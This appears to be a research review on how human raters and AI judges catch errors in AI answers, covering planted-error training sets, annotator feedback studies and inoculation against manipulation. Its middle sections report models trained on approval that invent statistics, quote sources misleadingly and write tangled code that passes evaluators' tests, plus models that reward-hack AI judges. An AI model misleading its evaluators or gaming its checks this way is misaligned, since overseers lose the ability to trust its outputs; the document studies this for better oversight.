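McAleese and colleagues found some errors that raters had missed by running CriticGPT on answers a rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with its comments. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without AI comments, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two samples weren't equivalent, but the method could supply practice items based on mistakes that had fooled a rater.

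The inserted bugs also differed in kind from natural ones. CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Even so, it found natural bugs better than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. People who practise on planted errors might likewise improve overall but learn to overlook types of error that were rare in their practice, though nobody has tested this with CriticGPT's training items.

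Planted flaws can be easier to find if they don't fit the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people read 50 contradictions that an AI model had inserted into scientific papers. They judged that 34% didn't follow coherently from the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A rater could learn to spot this poor fit instead of the errors, much as a baggage screener could learn to spot the visual artifacts of projected threats.

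Errors can also look natural individually but be unrepresentative as a group. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote 196 faulty programs in the style of students, and annotators thought that people had written 84% of them. But about two-thirds of the model's errors were tidy mistakes in conditions or boundary values. Real students' errors were more varied, and 28% of their programs fell outside the main categories.

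*FLAWS* (2025) used AI models to identify a scientific paper's main claims and then alter the text to undermine them, to avoid relying on a narrow list of error types. This produced more than 13,000 errors in 623 papers, and each error has a record of the change and an explanation. The errors concern the substance of each paper, but they are limited to what the models could generate.

Planted errors may not be enough to train raters, even when they closely match natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted arithmetic errors included nearly all the mistakes the model naturally made, but training on them failed to teach the model to correct its own mistakes. People may learn differently, but an employer should test trained raters on natural errors before assuming the training worked.

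### Errors that the makers can't recognise

If a mistake fools the whole expert panel, nobody on it can write the explanation that a gold item needs, so the answer is either left out of the set or included as correct. This problem may grow as models improve. In the 2026 tests, o3 identified the recorded error in 80% of the flawed medical answers, compared with 34% for individual clinicians. A model like this could suggest errors that experts had missed, but someone would still have to confirm them.

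Automatic tests can avoid this problem on tasks where a program can check the answer. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of programs for difficult coding problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. When the model made enough attempts, they found pairs that people struggled to tell apart in 20 minutes without running the code. The tests show which program is wrong even if no person has found the bug.

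### Feedback to annotators at work

Reviewing annotators' ordinary work and telling them what to improve avoids some of the difficulty of making a complete answer key. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups at IBM and an outside annotation company for about a year. The annotators asked an AI system questions, checked its answers against passages from a collection of documents, searched for more passages where necessary, and corrected the answers.

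Seven internal annotators could message the researchers directly, meet them by video and get immediate replies. Forty external annotators worked through the outside company, whose representative met the researchers weekly and decided how to pass on their feedback.

Rosenthal and colleagues wanted conversations that were difficult for the AI system, so they counted it as a good sign when annotators had to correct many of its answers. After a trial run, they told both groups that their questions were too easy, gave them better examples and added hints to the software.

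| Average per conversation | External, trial run | Internal, trial run | External, main task | Internal, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers edited | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

Both groups improved, but the internal annotators improved more. Part of the internal group's lead in the main task comes from having longer conversations, but they also edited a larger share of the answers (92%, compared with 71% for the external group). Reviewers later accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's. The external company had rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations before that review.

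Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that closer feedback raised quality but reduced quantity and diversity. Internal annotators averaged 60–75 minutes per conversation, and external annotators averaged 30–45. Over the whole project, the external group produced about 5,000 conversations and the internal group about 1,500. But the external group produced more because it was larger, since the average internal annotator produced more conversations than the average external one. A larger group also brings more varied questions, whatever feedback it gets.

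Feedback may not be the main reason for the difference in quality. The company paid external annotators for each accepted conversation, which encouraged speed, while internal annotators earned an hourly wage. The internal group also had more annotation experience. And internal annotators did the reviewing, so they may have favoured their own group's work.

A survey at the end suggests that practice alone didn't correct every misunderstanding. All seven internal annotators put the steps of the task in the right order, but three of the ten external annotators who said they had created more than 100 conversations got it wrong. Direct contact also helped the researchers find unclear instructions, and they used the internal group's questions to improve the guidance for everyone.

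AI models can give feedback much faster. Scale, a company that sells training data to AI developers, describes a system that comments on experts' solutions to difficult problems while they work. Two AI models solve the problem independently and debate any disagreement, and a third judges the result. The expert sees possible mistakes and suggestions, but not the correct answer. Scale reports that 15% of contributors engaged with the suggestions and that 87% of those changed a wrong answer to the right one.

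This is a vendor's account of its own product, with no comparison group. Its figures imply that the system helped about 13% of all contributors. Scale doesn't say how many people changed a correct answer to a wrong one, but in separate tests, its debate system flagged correct answers more often than a single model did. The contributors may also have needed the same help on the next problem.

### Training and later tests

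No published study appears to have trained people to grade AI answers using long items with known flaws, then tested them on new items weeks or months later. Recchia and colleagues built such items but did not use them to train people, and OpenAI used the bugs it inserted to train a model.

The closest evidence comes from peer reviewers of scientific papers. The medical journal *BMJ* sent its reviewers three papers, each with nine planted major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine, depending on the paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials of training, mentoring or feedback, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise.

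The *BMJ* experiment also tested whether a short course would help reviewers find the planted errors. Schroter and colleagues reported in 2004 that trained reviewers found about three of the nine errors soon after the course, while untrained reviewers found about two. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers had also become more likely to recommend rejection. Since every test paper was flawed, the experiment couldn't show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more good papers.

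## Practised evaluators and answers trained to win approval

Developers use raters' verdicts to train AI models, so a model's errors can change in response to its raters, unlike the planted errors in the *BMJ* experiment, which stayed the same whatever the reviewers learned. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, tested how accurately practised evaluators judge answers from models trained to win approval.

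### How the evaluators prepared

In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in that time.

In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program on them.

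Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, including teachers, writers and editors. For the programming task, they hired 20 students with Python experience. Each person judged ten practice items. The researchers then dropped people who were wrong too often, agreed blindly with the model, wrote careless tests or appeared to be using ChatGPT. This left 35 readers and 10 programmers. The paper doesn't describe any feedback on the practice items, so the practice may have served more to select evaluators than to teach them.

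Evaluators also earned more for being right, with $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. On programs, a fully confident verdict paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" always paid $2. Someone guessing would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, so Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

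### Higher approval without more correct answers

The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. They trained the other with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots.

For programming, Wen and colleagues observed that evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

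Evaluators then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which.

| | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

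Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models gave hardly any more correct answers. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase in misses.

The rise in evaluators' errors reflects more than greater leniency. Suppose half of the reading answers were wrong. In the first row of the table, leniency alone could have raised the miss rate to 65%, but evaluators would also have rejected fewer correct answers. By the standard signal detection formulas, the share of wrong verdicts would then have risen only from about 43% to 44%. It actually rose to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

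Evaluators were still trying after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after its training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). Most evaluators, including nine of the ten programmers, made more mistakes on the trained models' answers, so the increase in mistakes didn't come from just a few gullible people.

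The flawed rewards seem to have been responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models' accuracy improved and the miss rate rose much less.

However, the experiment did not test rater training, because every evaluator had practised and passed the same screening, and no unpractised group judged the same answers. Evaluators might have done even worse without the practice. The experiment shows only that ten practice items, screening and a bonus for accuracy did not stop miss rates from rising.

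### New kinds of error

Before the training, the reading model's arguments often undermined its own wrong answers. In one case, the argument started out defending answer A but ended up supporting answer B. After the training, its arguments more consistently supported whichever answer it had chosen.

Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One question was what might happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics about the benefits to national economies, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

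The trained model also used real quotations misleadingly. In one story, the characters called Belphins were robots. The model quoted lines that made them sound like an alien race, and the evaluator accepted the quotations as the evidence needed. A rater who only checked whether the quotations were genuine would have missed the error.

In the programming task, wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, usually three to five. One evaluator was completely certain that a program was correct after it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set.

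The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. On one problem, the original model's program was structured clearly enough for an evaluator to notice that it had left out a condition. The trained model's program was too complicated for the evaluator to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests instead, and the program passed them all.

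Many evaluators started by looking for code that would crash in unusual cases, for example by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes, so an evaluator who had learned from the original model to look for crashes and self-contradictions would have had less to find in the trained model's errors.

### The dispute over how the models were trained

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found two serious problems with the reading task.

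First, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the right answer, it answered no in 86–88% of cases.

Second, the reward models had no access to the passage. They scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward it for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

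They then ran a corrected version of the Chatbot Arena experiment. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and told it to reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. (The training curves in their appendix show a similar rise, from 36% to 70%.)

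Another run kept the newer model and instructions but again withheld the passage from the reward model and gave the model in training only a shortened version. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage was important for learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had in the original experiment. Changing the model and instructions was enough to remove that sign of trouble, so the missing text can't fully explain it.

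Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so it remains unknown whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing. A model can become more accurate and also more persuasive when it is wrong. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the miss rate rose, as in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Wrong answers that evaluators approved would then fall from 24% of all answers to 20%, even though evaluators would be much more likely to approve any given wrong answer.

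The corrected run also covers only one of the three comparisons. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement published with an online version of the critique. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human judges who don't have time to check a long text. They also said they had never rewarded the models for deceiving people or instructed them to do so, and they still regard the deception as unintended. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on very long texts, even if the leading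 AI developers can.

The critics' main complaint is hard to dismiss, because the original paper described its training as standard and didn't mention the missing text. A reader would have assumed that the model and the reward model both received the text the question was about. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

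The results are more useful as evidence about evaluators. Unlike the reward models, the evaluators had the passage in front of them, yet they approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from models rewarded for sounding right. This finding holds even if the training was unrealistic, but it applies only to evaluations done within the three-minute limit, because the experiment didn't test whether people would have caught the errors with more time.

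### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

More time doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each question online. All had completed a small version of the task beforehand. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

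For each question, participants did the following:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates.
3. They researched the question online without using AI.
4. They gave their final estimates.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's list of points to research. For example, one question was about the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4's argument was that one option used the word for crying and the other the word for screaming, and its list included looking up both words.

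Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Both groups could have done about as well by always agreeing with GPT-4. Specialists reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after reading them, and more confident still after 20 minutes of their own research. They moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could partly tell the difference.

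Judging by their explanations, many participants became more confident because they found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI. One participant who had followed the suggested research concluded that the AI's answer had to be correct because nothing disputed it. Recchia and colleagues also suspect that participants gained confidence whenever they found support for any part of the answer. A rater could approve the vaccine answer in the same way.

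The last 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, on top of $17.50 per question, but they too became more confident in wrong answers after researching the questions.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and were right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, with scores of 90% and 88%, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. This group was very small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, but its results raise the possibility that some raters would do better if they researched a question before seeing the AI's answer.

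In a separate experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants arguments for both possible answers before they discussed the question with an AI. This didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but those participants were right more often than the others when the AI's answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison. If the result holds up, raters might benefit from a habit of looking for the best case against an answer, as well as checking whether its claims have support.

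Recchia and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, didn't compare trained people with untrained ones. Their participants also judged answers from an ordinary version of GPT-4 that hadn't been specifically trained to fool them.

### When errors move away from what raters learned

A simple example with made-up numbers shows how a model could undo the benefit of rater training. Suppose its wrong answers contain two types of error. Type A might be an argument that contradicts itself, and type B an invented statistic. At first, 80% of the wrong answers are type A and 20% are type B. Raters approve 50% of type A errors and 60% of type B errors, so their miss rate is

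0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%

A course teaches raters to recognise type A errors and cuts their miss rate on them to 10%. It has no effect on type B errors. The overall miss rate falls to 20%.

The developer then uses the raters' verdicts to train the model. Of every 100 wrong answers, raters approve 8 with type A errors and 12 with type B errors. If each round of training makes each type of error more or less common in proportion to how often raters approved it, type A will make up 8/20, or 40%, of the wrong answers in the next round, and type B will make up 60%.

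| | Type A share of errors | Type B share of errors | Miss rate on live answers | Miss rate on the old gold set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 20% | 52% | 52% |
| After the course | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After one round of model training | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| After two rounds | 10% | 90% | 55% | 20% |

The raters have kept their skills, and they still miss 20% of the errors in the old gold set because it contains mostly type A errors. But they now approve more than half of the model's current errors.

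Without the course, the miss rate would have risen only from 52% to 53% after two rounds. So the trained raters end up approving a slightly larger share of errors than untrained raters would.

The course may still have helped by reducing the number of wrong answers the model gives. Suppose half of the model's answers are correct at the start and raters approve 80% of those. If the same rule applies to correct answers, 11% of all answers are wrong after two rounds with trained raters, compared with 30% with untrained ones. Wrong answers that raters approve make up 6% of all answers with the course and 16% without it. An employer should therefore track how many wrong answers raters approve, as well as the miss rate.

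The example assumes that the raters' skills are fixed, that learning about type A doesn't help with type B, and that the model can produce a type B error wherever it used to produce type A. But raters may notice the new pattern, or the model may be unable to produce a convincing type B error for many questions. Developers also usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which could slow the shift. However, a real model isn't limited to two types of error and might learn one that raters approve even more often.

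No experiment has tested this sequence with trained human raters. The best recent evidence of a similar process comes from AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. They knew the right answers but didn't use them in this training. The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became a worse guide to which answers were correct. The judge never changed, so the decline must have come from changes in the answers.

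A fixed judge can miss even obvious errors. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A person would probably notice that mistake, so results from AI judges can't show how quickly human raters' miss rates would rise.

### Refreshing the gold set

The employer in the example could detect the problem by making new gold items from the model's latest errors. After two rounds, 90% of those errors would be type B, and raters would approve 55% of the flawed items in the new set. Even a small set would usually be enough to show the change. If each set had 20 flawed items, a typical rater would miss about 11 in the new set and 4 in the old one.

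*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for AI judges that assess software agents. Each new release changes the work that an unchanged judge has to assess, so a judge that was accurate on one version may not be on the next. Employers should test raters again whenever the model changes, even if they scored well before.

Raters can also learn from the new items. If practice cut their miss rate on type B errors to 10%, their overall miss rate would fall from 55% to 10%. The model could then shift to a third type of error, so the employer would have to keep repeating the process.

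The new items need to include errors that raters approved. The employer can find some of these by giving specialists more time and better tools to check a random sample of approved answers.

The employer should also keep some old practice items. Suppose raters practise only on type B and forget what they learned about type A, so their miss rate on type A returns to 50%. Their overall miss rate would be only 14% at first, because type A errors are now rare. But further training of the model would make those errors common again, and the overall miss rate would rise to 24% after one round and 39% after two.

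A similar trade-off appeared on a small scale in *J-Zero* (2026), which updates an AI judge alongside the model it grades. On a separate test, the judge's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% on hard comparisons but fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on easy ones.

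## Inoculation against manipulation techniques

Practice items go out of date when a model starts making new kinds of error. A lesson about manipulation techniques might stay useful longer, because one technique can make many false claims convincing. Psychologists have mostly tested such lessons on news and social media posts. Their experiments usually show that people learn to recognise the techniques, but researchers disagree about whether people also get better at telling true claims from false ones.

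### McGuire's experiments

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He studied "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone in a society accepts, such as that people should brush their teeth. Someone who has never heard such a belief challenged has had no reason to prepare a defence, so a strong argument against it can be surprisingly effective.

Inoculation starts with a threat, which makes people realise that someone may attack a belief they hold. They then see weakened arguments against the belief, along with refutations. McGuire compared this treatment with giving people only arguments in favour of the belief. When people later read a strong attack, those who had seen the refutations changed their minds less than those who had seen only supportive arguments or nothing.

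Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, updated this design with a chatbot. They analysed results from 61 people, who each took four lessons about health and the environment. In each lesson, participants did the following:

1. They rated their certainty about a true claim on McGuire's 15-point scale.
2. They prepared in one of three ways, or skipped this step. They read an essay supporting the claim, wrote refutations of four misconceptions, or talked with a chatbot that raised the misconceptions and guided them to a refutation.
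3. They rated their certainty again.
4. They read a persuasive essay against the claim and gave a final rating.

| Preparation | Change in certainty after the hostile essay | Change over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Supportive essay | −1.8 | −0.5 |
| Writing refutations | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Chatbot | −0.5 | −1.4 |

The chatbot looks best in the first column and the supportive essay in the second, but only the chatbot's advantage over no preparation in the first column was clearly significant. When Szabó and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and topics, none of the three preparations had a significant effect. The results are too mixed to show that the chatbot works, or that refutations work better than supportive arguments.

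The hostile essays also used the same four misconceptions that participants had just discussed, so the experiment didn't test whether participants could resist new arguments. Because every belief the essays attacked was true, people who had only become more stubborn would have scored as well as people who had become better at judging arguments.

### From particular claims to general techniques

Refuting a claim in advance works only if the teacher knows which claim people will meet. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, argue for teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques instead. They point out that the facts behind a claim can be hard to establish, but many misleading claims rely on the same few tricks. One is the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no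 others.

The online game Bad News teaches six manipulation techniques by having players use them. The player plays a fake-news creator who chooses which stories to share and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. The six techniques are impersonating someone, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading a conspiracy theory, discrediting an opponent and trolling people. The game takes about 15 minutes.

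*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes the first large test of an inoculation game, which Roozenbeek and van der Linden published in 2019. More than 14,000 players rated the reliability of the same news items before and after playing, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings of three false items each fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of two true items barely changed.

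This test had no control group, so some of the change could have come from rating the same items twice. A 2020 experiment added a control group by randomly assigning some of its 198 participants to play Tetris instead of Bad News. Ratings of false items fell further among those who played Bad News. However, the test had 18 false items and only three true ones, and the published analysis left out the true ones.

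The false items in both tests used techniques from the game, so neither test could show whether players would recognise a technique the game doesn't cover.

### Short videos on YouTube and Instagram

Roozenbeek and colleagues also made five 90-second videos, each about one technique. The videos warn viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, explain the technique and show a harmless example. The example in the video on incoherent arguments is a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

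In five experiments with 5,416 people in the United States, some participants watched one of these videos and others watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts. For each post, participants saw at random either a version that used the technique or a similar version that didn't. The table shows how much the videos improved people's ability to tell the two versions apart, in standard deviations.

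| Technique | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The three smallest effects, of 0.10 and 0.11, were not statistically significant. For every technique, recognition improved about two to three times as much as judgements of trustworthiness. Judging trustworthiness was also not the same as judging truth, because the manipulative posts didn't have to be false.

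The posts covered different topics from the videos, so viewers could apply what they had learned to new subjects. But Roozenbeek and colleagues didn't test whether a video about one technique helps people resist another. They call this cross-protection, and cite an earlier study by Lewandowsky and Yesilada in which inoculation videos made people more resistant to both radical-Islamist and Islamophobic content. That is a hint of broader protection, but opposing groups may use the same techniques.

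Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, some of the people who had watched at least 30 seconds saw a single question, with four possible answers, asking which technique, if any, a headline used. One headline was "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." The researchers compared 11,432 responses from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who hadn't seen a video.

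Viewers did better, but the effect was small. The effect size (Cohen's *h*) was 0.09, which corresponds to a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.10 as the smallest effect that would interest them. The video on false dichotomies exceeded that threshold, at 0.13, but the one on emotional language reached only 0.05.

Every headline in the YouTube test used the technique from the video, so someone who had watched the video on emotional language could have chosen "emotional language" correctly without reading the headline.

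#### The Instagram study

In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) tried an even shorter lesson, a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation. They showed it to 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. Its example was an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer".

Between one and ten days later, Instagram showed users a poll about another emotionally manipulative headline. The poll offered two answers, fearmongering and false dilemma (another name for a false dichotomy). In the treated group, 59.6% chose the correct answer, fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the control group. This difference of 21 percentage points was much larger than the effect on YouTube, and the gap was similar in a second poll five months later.

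The result is weaker evidence than the size of the campaign suggests, because it rests on only 403 responses in each group. For the treated group, the researchers polled only people who had watched at least half of the video. About 12% of the people reached had done so, and fewer than 1% of those viewers answered. People who choose to watch an advertisement about manipulation may already be better at spotting it.

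Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign people at random, so van der Linden and colleagues grouped users by birth month, with those born in April, July or October as the control group. Birth month probably has little to do with skill at spotting manipulation, but this method can't correct for the extra selection in the treated group.

The poll also tested only whether people could name the technique used in one headline. Most people in the control group chose "false dilemma", so they did worse than they would have by guessing. They may have sensed that the headline was manipulative without knowing the right label. Because the only headline used the same technique as the video, the poll couldn't show whether viewers had become better at recognising other techniques, or had started to see fearmongering in headlines that didn't use it.

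### More skill or more suspicion?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five papers about Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They wanted to know whether players had learned to tell true news from false or had just become more suspicious of all news.

They separated the two with a method that requires fewer assumptions than d′. When people rate items from 1 to 7, each point on the scale can be a threshold. A researcher first counts every item rated below 2 as rejected, then every item rated below 3, and so on. Each threshold gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and these pairs can be plotted as a curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

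In the 2020 experiment, the average area rose from 0.73 to 0.75 for people who played Bad News, and from 0.70 to 0.71 for those who played Tetris. Neither change was significant. But after Bad News, people rated both true and false items as less reliable.

Pooling the papers gave a similar result. Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played an inoculation game and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suspicion rose by 0.57 in the game groups and 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference.

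Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games mostly make people more suspicious, and argue that distrusting true information can do more harm than believing a falsehood. For example, someone who rejects good evidence for a vaccine may refuse the vaccine. The evidence that the games increase suspicion is fairly strong, but the case that they don't improve skill is weaker, because the pooled results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations to a gain of nearly 0.4.

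*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pools 42 studies of several kinds of inoculation. Discernment, the difference between belief in true and false items, improved by 0.20 standard deviations in the 12 studies that measured it. Belief in true information also rose by 0.20 on average, whereas general suspicion would have lowered it. But this increase may come partly from lessons that taught facts about a particular subject, which raised belief in true information more than technique-based lessons did. Lessons about climate change had an especially strong effect.

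The most direct reply to the critics is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, who include two leading proponents of inoculation, Lewandowsky and van der Linden. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall.

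This is a much larger body of evidence than the critics had, but all of it comes from the proponents' own research group. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that pooling the experiments wouldn't remove a flaw they all shared. For example, if the test items had clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. Stafford also cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, in which people became more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. The new analysis still made Stafford more inclined to believe that inoculation works, though not certain.

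### How the test items could produce both results

Greater suspicion can look like better discernment if the true items are obvious. Suppose people call 60% of the false items in a test false. A lesson then lowers their threshold for calling something false by 0.55 standard deviations but teaches them nothing else. The table shows the effect in two tests, one with obscure true items and one with obvious ones.

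| True items | False items called false | True items called false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 60% → 79% | 40% → 62% | 20 → 17 points |
| Obvious | 60% → 79% | 1% → 4% | 59 → 75 points |

d′ stays the same in each test, at about 0.5 for the obscure items and 2.6 for the obvious ones. But a researcher who looked only at the difference in the last column would conclude that the lesson backfired slightly in the first test and worked well in the second.

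Measuring d′ or the area under the curve solves this problem only if suspicion affects both true and false items. Suspicion may not affect true items that people already know from the news. If the share of obvious true items called false had stayed at 1%, d′ would have risen from 2.6 to 3.1, even though people were no better at judging unfamiliar claims.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think this happened in the 2019 test of Bad News. Its two true items were that the United Kingdom would leave the European Union in 2019 and that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border. Players rated these items 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game. Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.88 to 0.91 in that test. The true items in the 2020 experiment were more obscure, with an average rating of 4.6, and the game had no detectable effect on discrimination there.

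When 18 of the 21 items in a test are false, people may notice and become more willing to call items false. One experiment used this mix in five tests over 13 weeks, and by the last test even the control group, which played Tetris, had become more suspicious. With only three true items, each person's false alarm rate is also very uncertain, so a real improvement in discrimination could go undetected.

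The critics' preferred items may have been unsuitable for a different reason. In the 2020 experiment, one true item was "Super Bowl overnight TV ratings hit 10-year low", and one false item was that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. Both are plain statements with no obvious sign of manipulation, so even a well-learned lesson about techniques gives people little help in telling which is true.

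In the video experiments, by contrast, the two versions of each post differed mainly in whether they used the technique, so a person who recognised it could easily tell them apart. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be partly right. Inoculation may help people tell good items from bad ones when mainly the bad ones use the technique, and mostly make them more suspicious otherwise.

To test this explanation, researchers could randomly vary how often the technique appears in true and false items. They would need enough true items, and these would need to be as unfamiliar as the false ones.

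### Recognising a technique and judging the truth

Even someone who recognises emotional language perfectly may be a poor judge of truth. Suppose half of all headlines are false, and 60% of the false ones and 40% of the true ones use emotional language. A reader who calls every emotional headline false and the rest true will be right 60% of the time. If emotional language is equally common in true and false headlines, this reader will do no better than guessing.

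In five studies published in 2024, with 7,286 participants in total, Pennycook and colleagues found that an inoculation lesson helped people spot emotional manipulation but did not, on its own, help them tell true content from false. Their judgements of truth improved only when the researchers added a prompt to think about accuracy. Perhaps the lesson drew people's attention to how a headline was written, and the prompt brought it back to whether the headline was likely to be true.

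The vaccine answer doesn't use emotional language, a false dichotomy or a personal attack. A lesson warning that technical vocabulary can make an unsupported claim sound scientific might suit raters better, but correct answers about chemistry also use technical vocabulary.

#### The misinformation playbook

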